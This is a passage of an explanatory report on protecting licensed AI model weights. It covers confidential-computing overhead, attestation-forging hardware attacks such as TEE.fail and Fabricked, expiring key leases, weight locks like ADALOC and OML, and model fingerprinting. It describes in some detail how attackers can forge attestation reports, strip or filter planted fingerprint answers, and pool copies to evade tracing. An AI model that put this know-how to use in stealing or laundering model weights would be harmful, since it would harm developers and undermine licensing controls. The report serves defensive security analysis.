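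### The cost in speed

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured how much these protections slow a model down. They ran the 7, 13 and 70 billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2 on Intel server processors with two kinds of protection. SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). They also ran the smallest model on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics chip rented from Microsoft.

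| Hardware | Protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | SGX | 4.8–6.2% |
| One Intel processor, same setting | TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
| Two Intel processors working together | TDX | 12.1–23.8% |
| Two Intel processors working together | SGX | Up to 230% |
| One Nvidia H100, 7-billion-weight model | Nvidia's own | 4.4–7.5% |

Few customers would reject a model for running 5 or 10 percent slower. The slowdown generally shrinks as the machine handles more requests at once, because it then spends more of its time calculating and less moving encrypted data. The slowdown grows when the model has to be split between processors. The 70-billion-weight model didn't fit in the memory of one processor, and on two it no longer generated text as fast as an average person reads.

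The largest commercial models have to be split much further. The 1-terabyte model from the first section would need at least 11 of the H100s in this study, which have 94 gigabytes of memory each. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other H100s. Traffic between protected H100 machines therefore has to go through their main processors, at no more than 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 for unprotected machines. Nvidia's newer B100 encrypts both the memory and the links, but no cloud company had offered it in protected mode yet, so Chrapek and colleagues could not test it. They expected the extra encryption to slow it down somewhat.

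The study's figures are therefore good evidence for small models but weak evidence for the ones developers most want to protect. Intel supplied the processors and some of the support for the study, though the results include a 230 percent slowdown, which is unfavorable to Intel. Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs, the chips it designs for AI, did not support confidential computing when she attended an industry workshop in October 2025.

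Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, protected models of up to 8 billion weights on a small circuit board with the kind of processor used in mobile devices. The first token of an answer arrived 5.2 to 28.3 percent later on average than without protection, and the rest came 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly. Their design protects the model from a user who has taken over the device's operating system, but not from physical attacks on the memory, because this type of processor leaves memory unencrypted.

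### Attacks on protected hardware

Memory encryption in servers is weaker than buyers might have assumed. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest protected servers from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the equipment costs less than $1,000 and the attacker needs physical access to the server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker must control the operating system, and says the attack is simple and takes three minutes. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

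The researchers broke two guarantees, the secrecy of the protected environment and the reliability of its attestation reports. They extracted cryptographic keys that the environment was supposed to hide, including the keys that sign those reports. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying the signing keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Nvidia's protection also failed because it relies on the main processor to attest to the graphics chip's trustworthiness.

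The loss of the signing keys is worse for a developer than the loss of secrecy on one machine, because anyone who has such a key can write a false report that would get the developer's key server to send the model's key to an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that a forged report could pass, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about networks whose members run their own servers, says that the forgery contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

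Intel and AMD both replied that they had never promised to stop this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations, and AMD gave the same reply to a different physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates released in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access and was also out of scope. But the forum post says an update cannot repair the memory encryption in Intel's existing processors, so a full remedy for TEE.fail may have to wait for new hardware.

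The makers' position is reasonable for cloud computing, the main market for these products. A cloud company has guards and cameras in its data centres, and a customer who rents a virtual machine there never gets near the server. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

A 2026 attack called Fabricked is more worrying for cloud customers because it doesn't require physical access, so a rogue administrator could in principle carry it out remotely. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack gives whoever runs an AMD server full access to protected memory and lets them forge attestation reports, and that it succeeded every time the researchers tried it. If a chip maker fixes such a flaw, the developer can withhold keys from machines without the fix, as long as those machines can't forge a report saying they have it.

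The hardware still has some use despite these results, because an administrator who could have copied readable weights now has to carry out an attack. That may be enough to stop a rogue employee in a guarded data centre. But the equipment for TEE.fail costs almost nothing compared with what a closed model is worth.

### A machine in the licensee's own building

Anthropic wrote that, for the time being, it would rely on its "compute providers to maintain security at the physical datacenter". When a licensee runs the model in its own server room, the licensee is the compute provider. Its management decides who enters the room and what the cameras record. If it tries to extract the weights, it can take as long as it likes, needs to succeed only once, and can explain a damaged server as a hardware fault.

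A licensee could get the weights without attacking the server the developer supplied. It could buy another of the same type, extract that machine's signing key and use the key to request the weights. The developer could prevent this by keeping a list of individual chips, each of which has its own signing identity, and releasing decryption keys only to those. A developer that wants to rely on protected hardware in someone else's building should probably also supply the servers, or at least register them before delivery.

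The developer could then seal the hardware in an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two kinds. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks that an inspector can find if someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the chip before an intruder can extract its keys. Tamper-evident enclosures help the developer trace and penalise a breach, but the weights may have been stolen months before an inspector sees the marks. A tamper-responsive enclosure can prevent the theft if it reacts fast enough, but it can also destroy an expensive machine by mistake, so Petrie and Aarne list a low rate of false alarms among their design goals.

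Inspections make a tamper-evident seal useful. The attack takes minutes, so an inspector is very unlikely to witness it, but should be able to find a broken seal or a missing server afterwards. The developer can refuse to renew its keys until an inspector has checked the seals. A licensee that had already copied the weights would not need the renewal, but it would have to explain the broken seal or turn the inspector away. Either would give the developer evidence months before a leak became public.

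An employee of the developer could work on site and check the seals every day. On an air-gapped network, this person could also carry in keys by hand, each valid for one day, with no need for an outside connection. The American officer in the Jupiter launch van had a similar job, and like him, the employee would depend on the other side's guards to open the gate. If the guards refused, the developer would know at once that something was wrong, and the model would stop when the last key expired.

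### Keys that expire

In the basic procedure, the developer releases the key when the model starts and has no further control until the next restart, which could be months away. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing a retired environment's access to the key server, but that only stops the environment from fetching the key again. To withdraw a model that is already running, the developer needs a lease, which is a key with an expiry date. The loader erases the key and the decrypted weights on that date unless a renewal has arrived. The licensee can't edit the loader to ignore the date, because the edited version would have a different hash and the key server would reject it.

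Suppose the lease lasts 30 days, and the developer decides to withdraw the model just after renewing it. The licensee can go on using the model for the full 30 days. If a lease lasts *L* days and the machine renews it every *r* days, then:

longest use after withdrawal = *L*

shortest time the model is sure to run without a connection = *L* − *r*

The second line describes a connection that fails just before a renewal is due.

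| Lease | Renewal | Longest use after withdrawal | Time the model is sure to run without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 1 day | Every hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 30 days | Every day | 30 days | 29 days |
| 30 days | Every 30 days | 30 days | None |
| 180 days | Every 30 days | 180 days | 150 days |

Frequent renewal helps the customer and has little downside for the developer, as the two 30-day leases show. But the customer wants a longer lease, and the developer wants a shorter one. A lease that lets a customer run the model for a month without a connection also lets it keep using the model for a month after the developer withdraws permission, whatever it is using the model for.

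The loader also has to check the date, and a licensee that owns the machine could set its clock back. Petrie and Aarne therefore include accurate timekeeping in their requirements. A lease could instead cover a fixed number of tokens, which requires no clock. If a licensee normally uses 3 million tokens a day, a lease for 90 million would last about a month. But a licensee that knew the developer was about to withdraw could ration itself to 1 million a day and continue for three months. The loader would also need a counter that the licensee couldn't reset by restoring an old backup.

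Customers have good reason to dislike leases. A 30-day lease will shut down a hospital's model if the developer goes bankrupt, loses its key server or has a billing dispute with the hospital. The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a veto over its operations, and an expiring key gives the supplier a veto that takes effect when the lease ends. The contract could require the developer to keep renewing during a notice period, or allow an escrow agent to renew while a court considers the dispute. Either measure would also give a licensee that is misusing the model more time to continue.

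Different machines could have leases of different lengths. In a hospital with 20 servers, the one serving the emergency department might have a 90-day lease, and the other 19 might have one-day leases. After a withdrawal, the hospital would keep 5 percent of its capacity for up to three months, which would be enough for its most urgent work but much less useful for a large forbidden project.

A developer might also lock only the part of a model it most wants to be able to withdraw. In *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, Cai, An and colleagues (2025) put specialist knowledge into adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The main model runs on ordinary graphics chips and uses adapters held in a protected environment. The adapters' owner can withdraw them by destroying that environment. This design ran 8.1 to 11.9 times faster than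 putting everything in a protected processor, but they tested it only on small models, such as one with about a billion weights. The main model remains exposed, so the design would suit a developer whose main model is already public and whose valuable work is in the adapters.

### Chips that enforce rules themselves

A lease relies on the loader to stop the model, but some researchers would rather build rules into the chips. Petrie and Aarne call their version flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Their report, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, mainly concerns governments and AI companies that want to prove to each other how they are using their chips. A second processor beside each AI chip would monitor what the chip does, check it against a set of rules and be able to block it. A sealed enclosure would surround both. The parties could agree in advance whose approval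 is needed to change the rules, so a licensee could insist that its own approval be required.

Most of this exists only as a design. The protected processors and graphics chips already on sale can report what software they are running, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using them to build records of how a model was trained. The rest would require changes to the hardware or its firmware, the low-level code that controls a chip.

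Firmware would be the quickest to change. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that stops the chip unless the maker or a regulator occasionally authorises it to continue. If the authorisation is a signed file that someone can bring in on a disk, this also works on an air-gapped network, an arrangement known as offline licensing. Changing the firmware would require the makers' help, because modern chips run only firmware that the maker has signed, although physical attacks can defeat the signature check on some devices.

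Adding the second processor to existing equipment would take longer, and building it into new chips would take longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building it into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and the rest is the time until older chips become too slow for the most advanced work. A maker that started at the beginning of 2027 would finish between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

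Those dates are for a system that covers the whole industry. A developer that only wanted to protect its licensed models wouldn't have to wait for old chips to go out of use, because it could license the weights only for machines with the new ones. It would still have to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, because otherwise a licensee could copy them to a chip that doesn't enforce the rules.

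A chip licence is also less selective than a key for one model. When it expires, the chip stops running everything, including models from other developers and software the customer wrote. Customers who worry about losing one supplier's model would have more reason to worry about a chip licence.

Location checks need less from the hardware. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times how long the signed answer takes to come back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Such a check could help enforce a licence that restricts a model to one country. It fails if someone has extracted the chip's signing key, because a different computer could then answer from the permitted place.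 It also doesn't work on an air-gapped machine, which can't answer the server.

Political interest in verifying where chips are comes mainly from smuggling. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have required the most advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before American companies could export them. It would not have required the chips to check whether a customer had permission to run a particular model.

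Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, was still presenting rule-enforcing chips as a proposal in April 2026. He would put them under an international body with a role like the IAEA's, and argues that no single layer of protection, whether hardware, software, institutions or legal liability, covers every threat. The EU's AI Act, as he describes it, sorts models largely by the amount of computing used to train them. That threshold determines which developers have to protect their weights, but it doesn't provide a chip for doing so.

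## Locks and fingerprints built into the weights

Protected hardware hides the weights while a model runs, but anyone who gets past it has an ordinary file that works on any suitable machine. Some researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the weights themselves, so that every copy includes it. A weight lock changes the weights so that the model works badly without a secret key. A fingerprint leaves the model working normally but adds a hidden, testable mark that shows whose copy it is.

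### A key made of missing weights

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a weight lock called ADALOC. A neural network has layers of simple units called neurons, each with its own weights, and a few neurons in each layer matter far more than the rest. ADALOC adds up the absolute values of each neuron's weights, picks the 5 percent of neurons with the highest totals, and sets their weights to zero. The key is a list of those weights' positions and original values.

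In a layer of 20 neurons, for example, ADALOC would pick one. If that neuron's weights were 3, −4 and 2, the locked file would have zeros in their place, and the key would record the three numbers and their positions. Anyone with the key can put the numbers back and restore the model exactly.

The damage builds up because each layer works on the output of the one before. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the model's output can vary, and show that removing a share α of the weights from each of *L* layers multiplies the main part of that limit by (1 − α)ᴸ or less. With 5 percent removed from each of 152 layers, (1 − α)ᴸ is about 0.0004. With 12 layers it is 0.54, which would not by itself make a model useless, so the case for the lock depends mostly on measurements.

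Earlier locks tended to fail when someone trained the locked model further on new data, a process called fine-tuning. To avoid this, ADALOC confines the owner's updates to the weights in the key and freezes all the others. The developer can then deliver an update by sending a new key, without changing the locked file. For the 1-terabyte model from the first section, the key would be about 50 gigabytes. Updating so few weights can reduce accuracy. The language model DeBERTa scored 66.2 percent on a test of sentiment in tweets after an update through the key, compared with 74.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. On image tests, the two methods usually had similar scores.

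The table shows accuracy with and without the key. The last column gives the best result Wang and colleagues obtained when they attacked their own lock.

| Model and test | Random guessing | With the key | Without the key | After attempted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, handwritten digits (MNIST), before any update | 10% | 98.3% | 10.0% | Not reported |
| ResNet-152, updated for clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10% | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
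| ResNet-152, updated for photos in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-152, updated for photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100, no update | 1% | 81.4% | 1.2% | Not reported |
| BERT, news articles in four classes, no update | 25% | 87.2% | 25.3% | Not reported |

In the recovery test, the attacker fine-tuned the locked model on up to a fifth of the relevant data. The resulting model did better than guessing, but not well enough to be worth stealing. Wang and colleagues did not run the other attacks they list, such as distillation, and relied instead on the analysis of an earlier lock. They also left out attackers who exploit the rule that selects the key, a serious omission because an attacker can tell from the zeros exactly which weights are missing. They cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions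 of years to crack a network protected in this way, but an attacker can use any weights that work, even if they differ from the originals.

These tests covered only models that sort inputs into categories, not models that write text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a generative model may spread its abilities more widely, which could make the key smaller or less stable. An attacker could also get training data for a language model more easily, since so much text is public.

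The ADALOC results come from the team that designed it, and the paper cites no outside attempt to break it. The same team also tested three older locks. After a model had been fine-tuned for CIFAR-100, people without the key scored between 76.3 and 87.0 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for authorised users. Two of these locks, AdvParams and NNSplitter, came from other groups, so this was an outside test of them, though by a rival. Both had worked well while the model stayed unchanged. ADALOC could have a similar weakness that its designers did not think to test for.

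### After the licensee has had the key

A leaked ADALOC key works for anyone who also has the locked file. A 50-gigabyte key would take 40 seconds to copy over the 10-gigabit link from the first section. Wang and colleagues suggest changing the key after each update, so that an exposed key cannot unlock later versions. But if the update changes only the weights in the key, the old key still restores the old version, and the developer cannot cancel that key.

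A licensee authorised to run the model is a harder problem, because it must combine the key with the file to do so. If it does this in ordinary memory, it can save the complete model and ignore the lock from then on. Wang and colleagues assume that a trusted execution environment protects the key, and they exclude attacks on that environment. Even if the environment is secure, the licensee could see the numbers that pass in and out of the protected part, and might be able to train a substitute for it. The reported recovery test did not give the attacker any record of these numbers.

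ADALOC therefore protects best against a thief who takes the locked file without the key. Ordinary encryption also protects against that thief, with a key of a few dozen bytes, and leaves nothing to fine-tune. ADALOC's advantage is that only 5 percent of the model has to be in protected hardware, while the rest runs on normal chips. That could matter a lot on a phone, where Wang and colleagues put the usual protected memory at about 10 megabytes. For a frontier model on a server, the protected part would still be 50 gigabytes.

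### Permission for every answer

Cheng and colleagues, who showed how easily a licensee could delete a simple licence check, also set out what a better lock would have to achieve. Their proposal is called OML, for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". The user would run the model on its own machine but need the owner's permission for each input:

1. The user computes a short code from the input and sends it to the owner.
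2. The owner uses a secret key to turn the code into a permission, and sends it back.
3. The user gives the model both the input and the permission. The model produces a good answer only if they match.

They define security through two contests. In the first, an attacker gets the file, obtains permission for *N* inputs, and builds a separate model that needs no permission. The attacker wins if this model does about as well as the original on a new input. In the second, the attacker tries to forge a permission for a new input. The lock is secure if no attacker with a stated amount of time and number of permissions has more than a stated small probability of winning either contest. This is an unusually exact version of effective control because it specifies both the attacker and the degree of protection.

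No lock can meet this standard perfectly. Cheng and colleagues prove that an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions can always reconstruct the model from its answers. They also derive a limit on how many answers the owner can safely authorise:

*N* < *c* × (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) ÷ *ε*²

Here *d* measures the complexity of the model, *ε* is the error the attacker will tolerate, *δ* is the chance that the attack fails, and *c* is an unspecified constant. The formula can't give an actual number for a commercial model, but it shows that the limit falls steeply as the attacker tolerates more error. If the tolerated error doubles, the first part of the limit falls to a quarter. A busy customer might exceed the limit in normal business use.

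In a talk, Cheng and colleagues propose a design in which the owner keeps a very small part of the computation, the "critical compute", and hands over the rest. The licensee would do nearly all the work on its own machines but could not finish without the owner. The owner could count every use and withdraw the model at once by refusing to do its part. The licensee would need a connection to the owner's part for every answer, which rules out an air-gapped network unless that part runs in a protected device on the licensee's premises.

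The licensee could also try to train a replacement for the missing part. Cheng and colleagues calculate the cost as the price of each query times the number of queries needed, plus the cost of training. If the attack took 100 million queries at a tenth of a cent each, an outsider would pay $100,000 for them, but a licensee that had bought that many answers for its ordinary work would already have what it needed.

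Most of OML is still a proposal:

| Design | State of the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled program code that hides the permission check | Usable now | A skilled attacker can unscramble it |
| Model inside a trusted execution environment | In use on ordinary processors; newer for graphics chips | Depends on the chip maker |
| Computation on encrypted weights | Works in principle | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
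| Small protected part, with the rest scrambled | Described step by step, without test results | Depends on how hard the small part is to replace |
| OML 1.0, which uses fingerprints | Built and tested on models with 7 billion weights | Finds misuse only afterwards |

OML 1.0 replaces the lock with fingerprints and a deposit. The licensee receives a working model, promises to report every use, and puts up a deposit. Testers pose as customers of the licensee's service and ask questions to which the owner has planted unusual answers. If a planted answer comes back and there is no record of permission, the licensee loses its deposit. Cheng and colleagues calculate that, with 1,024 such questions, a licensee that hid more than 1.4 percent of its use would have less than one chance in a million of escaping detection. This assumes that the licensee cannot recognise the questions and that all of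 them still produce the planted answers.

OML 1.0 acknowledges that testers cannot catch private use and that once a licensee has the model, it is "impossible to revert the access". It has no lock to break, so further training and leaked secrets can only make misuse harder to trace.

### Secret prompts with planted answers

To plant an answer, the developer chooses a question and a reply, then fine-tunes the model until it gives that reply. The question has to look natural, or the licensee could filter it out. The reply has to be one that other models seldom give, but learning an absurd reply may damage the model. For example, the developer might train the model to answer "quince" when asked "Which fruit should I put in a winter pie?"

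Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, automate the choice of answers. Their method ranks the words the model might produce next by likelihood, skips the top words that together account for 80 percent of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. During fine-tuning, they mix in ordinary text and keep pulling the weights back towards the original so that the rest of the model changes little. They planted 24,576 answers in a Llama model with 8 billion weights without a significant loss on standard tests. Earlier methods had planted a few hundred at most.

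The developer can then plant a different set of questions and answers in each licensee's copy. If a suspicious service appears, the developer can test it without seeing the weights by signing up as a customer, asking the questions from each set and counting the matching answers.

### The chance of accusing the wrong licensee

Suppose that each licensee's copy has 20 planted prompts, and that a model without a given planted answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing it anyway. The developer declares a match when at least three of the 20 answers are right. There are 1,140 ways to choose three prompts from 20, so the chance of exactly three accidental matches is:

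1,140 × 0.001³ × 0.999¹⁷ ≈ 1.12 in a million

Four or more accidental matches are so rare that they hardly change the total, which is about 1 in 900,000. If the developer compares the suspicious model with each of 1,000 licensees' sets, the chance of at least one false match rises to about 1 in 900. The developer can rely on the smaller figure only if it already suspects one licensee for other reasons.

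The calculation assumes that one accidental match doesn't make another more likely. Similar prompts would break this assumption. If the 20 prompts fell into five groups of four, and the prompts in each group always matched or failed together, a single coincidence would produce four matches. The risk would then be about 1 in 200 for each licensee.

The 1-in-1,000 figure also needs checking for each method. In work by Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, the original model gave the planted answers an average probability of 1.4 percent. If a service picked its words according to those probabilities, a threshold of three matches would falsely flag about 1 licensee in 380, and a search across 1,000 licensees would almost certainly lead to a false accusation. (A service that always used the most likely word would match much less often.) Requiring six matches solves this problem but makes a genuine copy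 harder to recognise after some of its planted answers are lost.

| Matches required out of 20 | False match across 1,000 licensees, at 0.1% per prompt | The same, at 1.4% per prompt | Genuine copy recognised if half the answers survive | Genuine copy recognised if a tenth survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 900 | 93% | 99.98% | 32% |
| 6 | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 98% | 1% |

Planting more answers is a better solution. Because the developer picks each answer at random from three candidates, a model that hasn't learned the choice can match at most a third of them on average, however it behaves. The random choices are also independent of one another, so the developer no longer has to assume that the matches are. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues use this to prove a limit on the false-match rate. With *M* prompts, *m* matches and *k* candidates for each answer, the rate is at most:

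exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²), provided *m* is more than *M*/*k*

With 1,024 prompts and three candidates, 512 matches would occur by chance less than once in 10²⁴ tries, so the developer could still identify with great confidence a copy that had lost half its planted answers. A large supply of prompts also helps because a service may record a prompt and block it next time, so the developer should assume each one will work only once.

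### Further training, merging and compression

A licensee may unintentionally damage a fingerprint by adapting the model to its work. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Mistral model on 50,000 general instructions. It kept 254 of 256 planted answers, 712 of 1,024, and 1,171 of 8,192. The improved method of Nasery, Hayase and colleagues kept 77 percent of 1,024 answers after training on the same kind of data, and more than 60 percent of 8,192. Even a set of 20 should usually keep enough answers after such training to meet a threshold of three.

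Other tests are less reassuring, and their results conflict. *DNF* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased every planted answer from an older scheme, Chain & Hash, but none from another, Instructional Fingerprinting. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested Instructional Fingerprinting against fine-tuning on French conversations. The fingerprint failed completely on two small models and kept 40 percent of its answers on a larger one. A fingerprint that survives one training set may therefore disappear after another, and the developer won't know which data a licensee will use. The fingerprint in *ForgetMark* (2026) also faded gradually as training continued.

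A second threat is merging, in which people blend the weights of two models of the same design, often to get the skills of both. This dilutes any mark that one of them has. In the *DNF* tests, the Chain & Hash fingerprint had largely vanished by the time the marked model's share of the mixture fell to about half. *FPEdit* (2025) also found that its fingerprint weakened as the share of clean weights grew. *KinGuard* (2026) reports close to 100 percent survival for its own method at every ratio tested, while the older schemes' fingerprints soon disappeared.

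If a leaker merges several licensees' marked copies, the result can even help the developer, because the merged model can be traced to all of them. Cheng and colleagues averaged four copies with 256 planted answers each, and all 1,024 answers still worked when the questions were in natural language. When the questions were random text, between 72 and 93 percent still worked.

Fingerprints survive compression better than they survive other changes to a model. In *FPEdit*, almost all the planted answers survived quantization, and more than 90 percent on average survived the removal of 5 to 20 percent of the model's structure. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also found that its fingerprint still worked after quantization. These results are useful evidence for a case like miqu, where the leaked copy was watermarked and quantized. But a thief smuggling weights through a slow connection might compress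 them much more than ordinary quantization does.

Nearly all these results come from the schemes' designers, who tend to find that their own method beats older ones. The tested models were also small, mostly with 8 billion weights or fewer.

### Hiding the mark on purpose

A dishonest licensee would go further than routine fine-tuning. The 2025 survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes MEraser, a method that aims to remove planted answers while keeping the model useful. The licensee may not need to remove them, because it controls the service through which the developer queries the model.

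Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested what such a licensee could do against ten recent fingerprinting schemes. The licensee knew how each scheme worked but not which prompts the developer had chosen, and had to keep the service useful to ordinary customers. Under attack, every planted prompt failed to identify the model in eight of the schemes. In the other two, 94 percent and 65 percent of the prompts failed.

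This is stronger evidence than the survival tests because the attacks were tailored to how each scheme works. Several of the researchers had also helped design one of the eight schemes that failed completely, the one with 24,576 planted answers, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weakness.

A developer could offset the two partial failures by using more prompts. If 94 percent of prompts fail, a set of 20 would reach three matches only about 11 percent of the time. A set of 1,000 would give about 60 matches, compared with the one expected if 1 in 1,000 prompts matched by chance. But extra prompts do not help when all of them fail, as they did for most of the schemes.

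The scheme that held up best slightly changes how often the model uses certain words when it writes about a chosen subject, instead of using fixed answers. The developer then looks for the pattern across many answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* describes a method of this type that survived every attack in the paper's own tests, including rewording of the answers. The 65 percent result suggests that success in a paper's own tests doesn't hold against every attacker.

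These attacks filter what customers can ask or see, but they leave the fingerprint in the weights. If someone posts the weights publicly, as happened with LLaMA and miqu, the developer can download them and ask the planted questions on its own machine, without the filter. If a company uses its copy only in-house, the developer has no way to ask it those questions.

### Licensees who pool their copies

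Giving each licensee different planted answers creates a new weakness, because licensees can compare their copies. If three licensees ask their copies the same question and one copy gives an odd answer, they have probably found a planted prompt. If the licensees run a joint service, it can refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, so it never reveals a planted answer that only one copy has.

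*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the example of film reviewers who each receive a slightly different copy of a film. Several reviewers might splice together scenes from their copies and leak the result. A "fingerprinting code" arranges the differences between copies so that the distributor can still identify at least one of the leakers, provided the group is no larger than a preset limit.

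Nasery, Hayase and colleagues do something similar by giving each planted prompt to a random selection of licensees. Their test had 2,048 marked copies, each with a 24.3 percent chance of receiving any given prompt. If three licensees conspire, the chance that all three have a particular prompt is 0.243³, or about 1.4 percent, so they would share about 29 of 2,048 prompts. Their copies would agree on the answers to those prompts, so the service would give the planted answers. Each conspirator's copy would contain all 29 prompts, while an innocent licensee's would contain about seven of them by chance. With about 2,000 prompts in total, or about 500 in each copy, the method identified a conspirator almost every time.

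Detection becomes much harder with larger groups. The number of prompts sufficient to guarantee it grows in proportion to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹, where *K* is the number of conspirators. Going from three conspirators to four multiplies the number of prompts by about 25, while adding licensees who do not conspire increases it only slowly. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues expect groups to stay small because a group of *K* has to run *K* copies of the model for every answer. That is plausible for a cheap commercial service but less so for a government that cares more about secrecy than cost. They left the combination of pooling and fine-tuning to later work.

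*BlackCATT* (2026) studied pooling in federated learning, where several parties train one model together. Putting a different mark in each copy was not enough to trace a leak, but a scheme designed to handle pooling did much better. Conspirators who pooled their copies also could not reliably estimate their chances of being caught, which may deter a company with a lot to lose, even if the tracing would have failed.

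### Whose model, whose copy and who leaked it

If every copy of a model has the same planted answers, a developer can use them to show that a service is running its model. The answers can point to a particular licensee only if that licensee's copy has its own set.

Even a perfect match with one licensee's set of fingerprints does not show who took the file. A rogue employee might have posted it, management might have sold it, or a thief might have broken into the licensee's servers. When the miqu model leaked, a fingerprint could at most have led Mistral to the customer, and someone would still have had to find the employee responsible.

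The copy might also have leaked from the developer, whose staff made it and may have kept a duplicate. Because the developer knows every planted answer, a licensee could also accuse it of inventing the evidence. The developer can partly answer that charge by depositing a hash of the prompts and answers with a neutral party before delivery, which would prove that it did not choose them after seeing the suspicious model's output. To guard against dishonest testers, Cheng and colleagues would give them the questions but not the answers, so they could not report a match without getting the answer from a marked model. Neither precaution rules out a leak from the developer's own storage.

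A contract could make the licensee responsible for any leak of its copy, no matter who took it. The developer would then have to prove only whose copy had leaked. But a careful licensee would presumably refuse to sign unless the developer could show that it had deleted its own duplicate of that copy, and a developer's deletion is as hard to verify as a licensee's.
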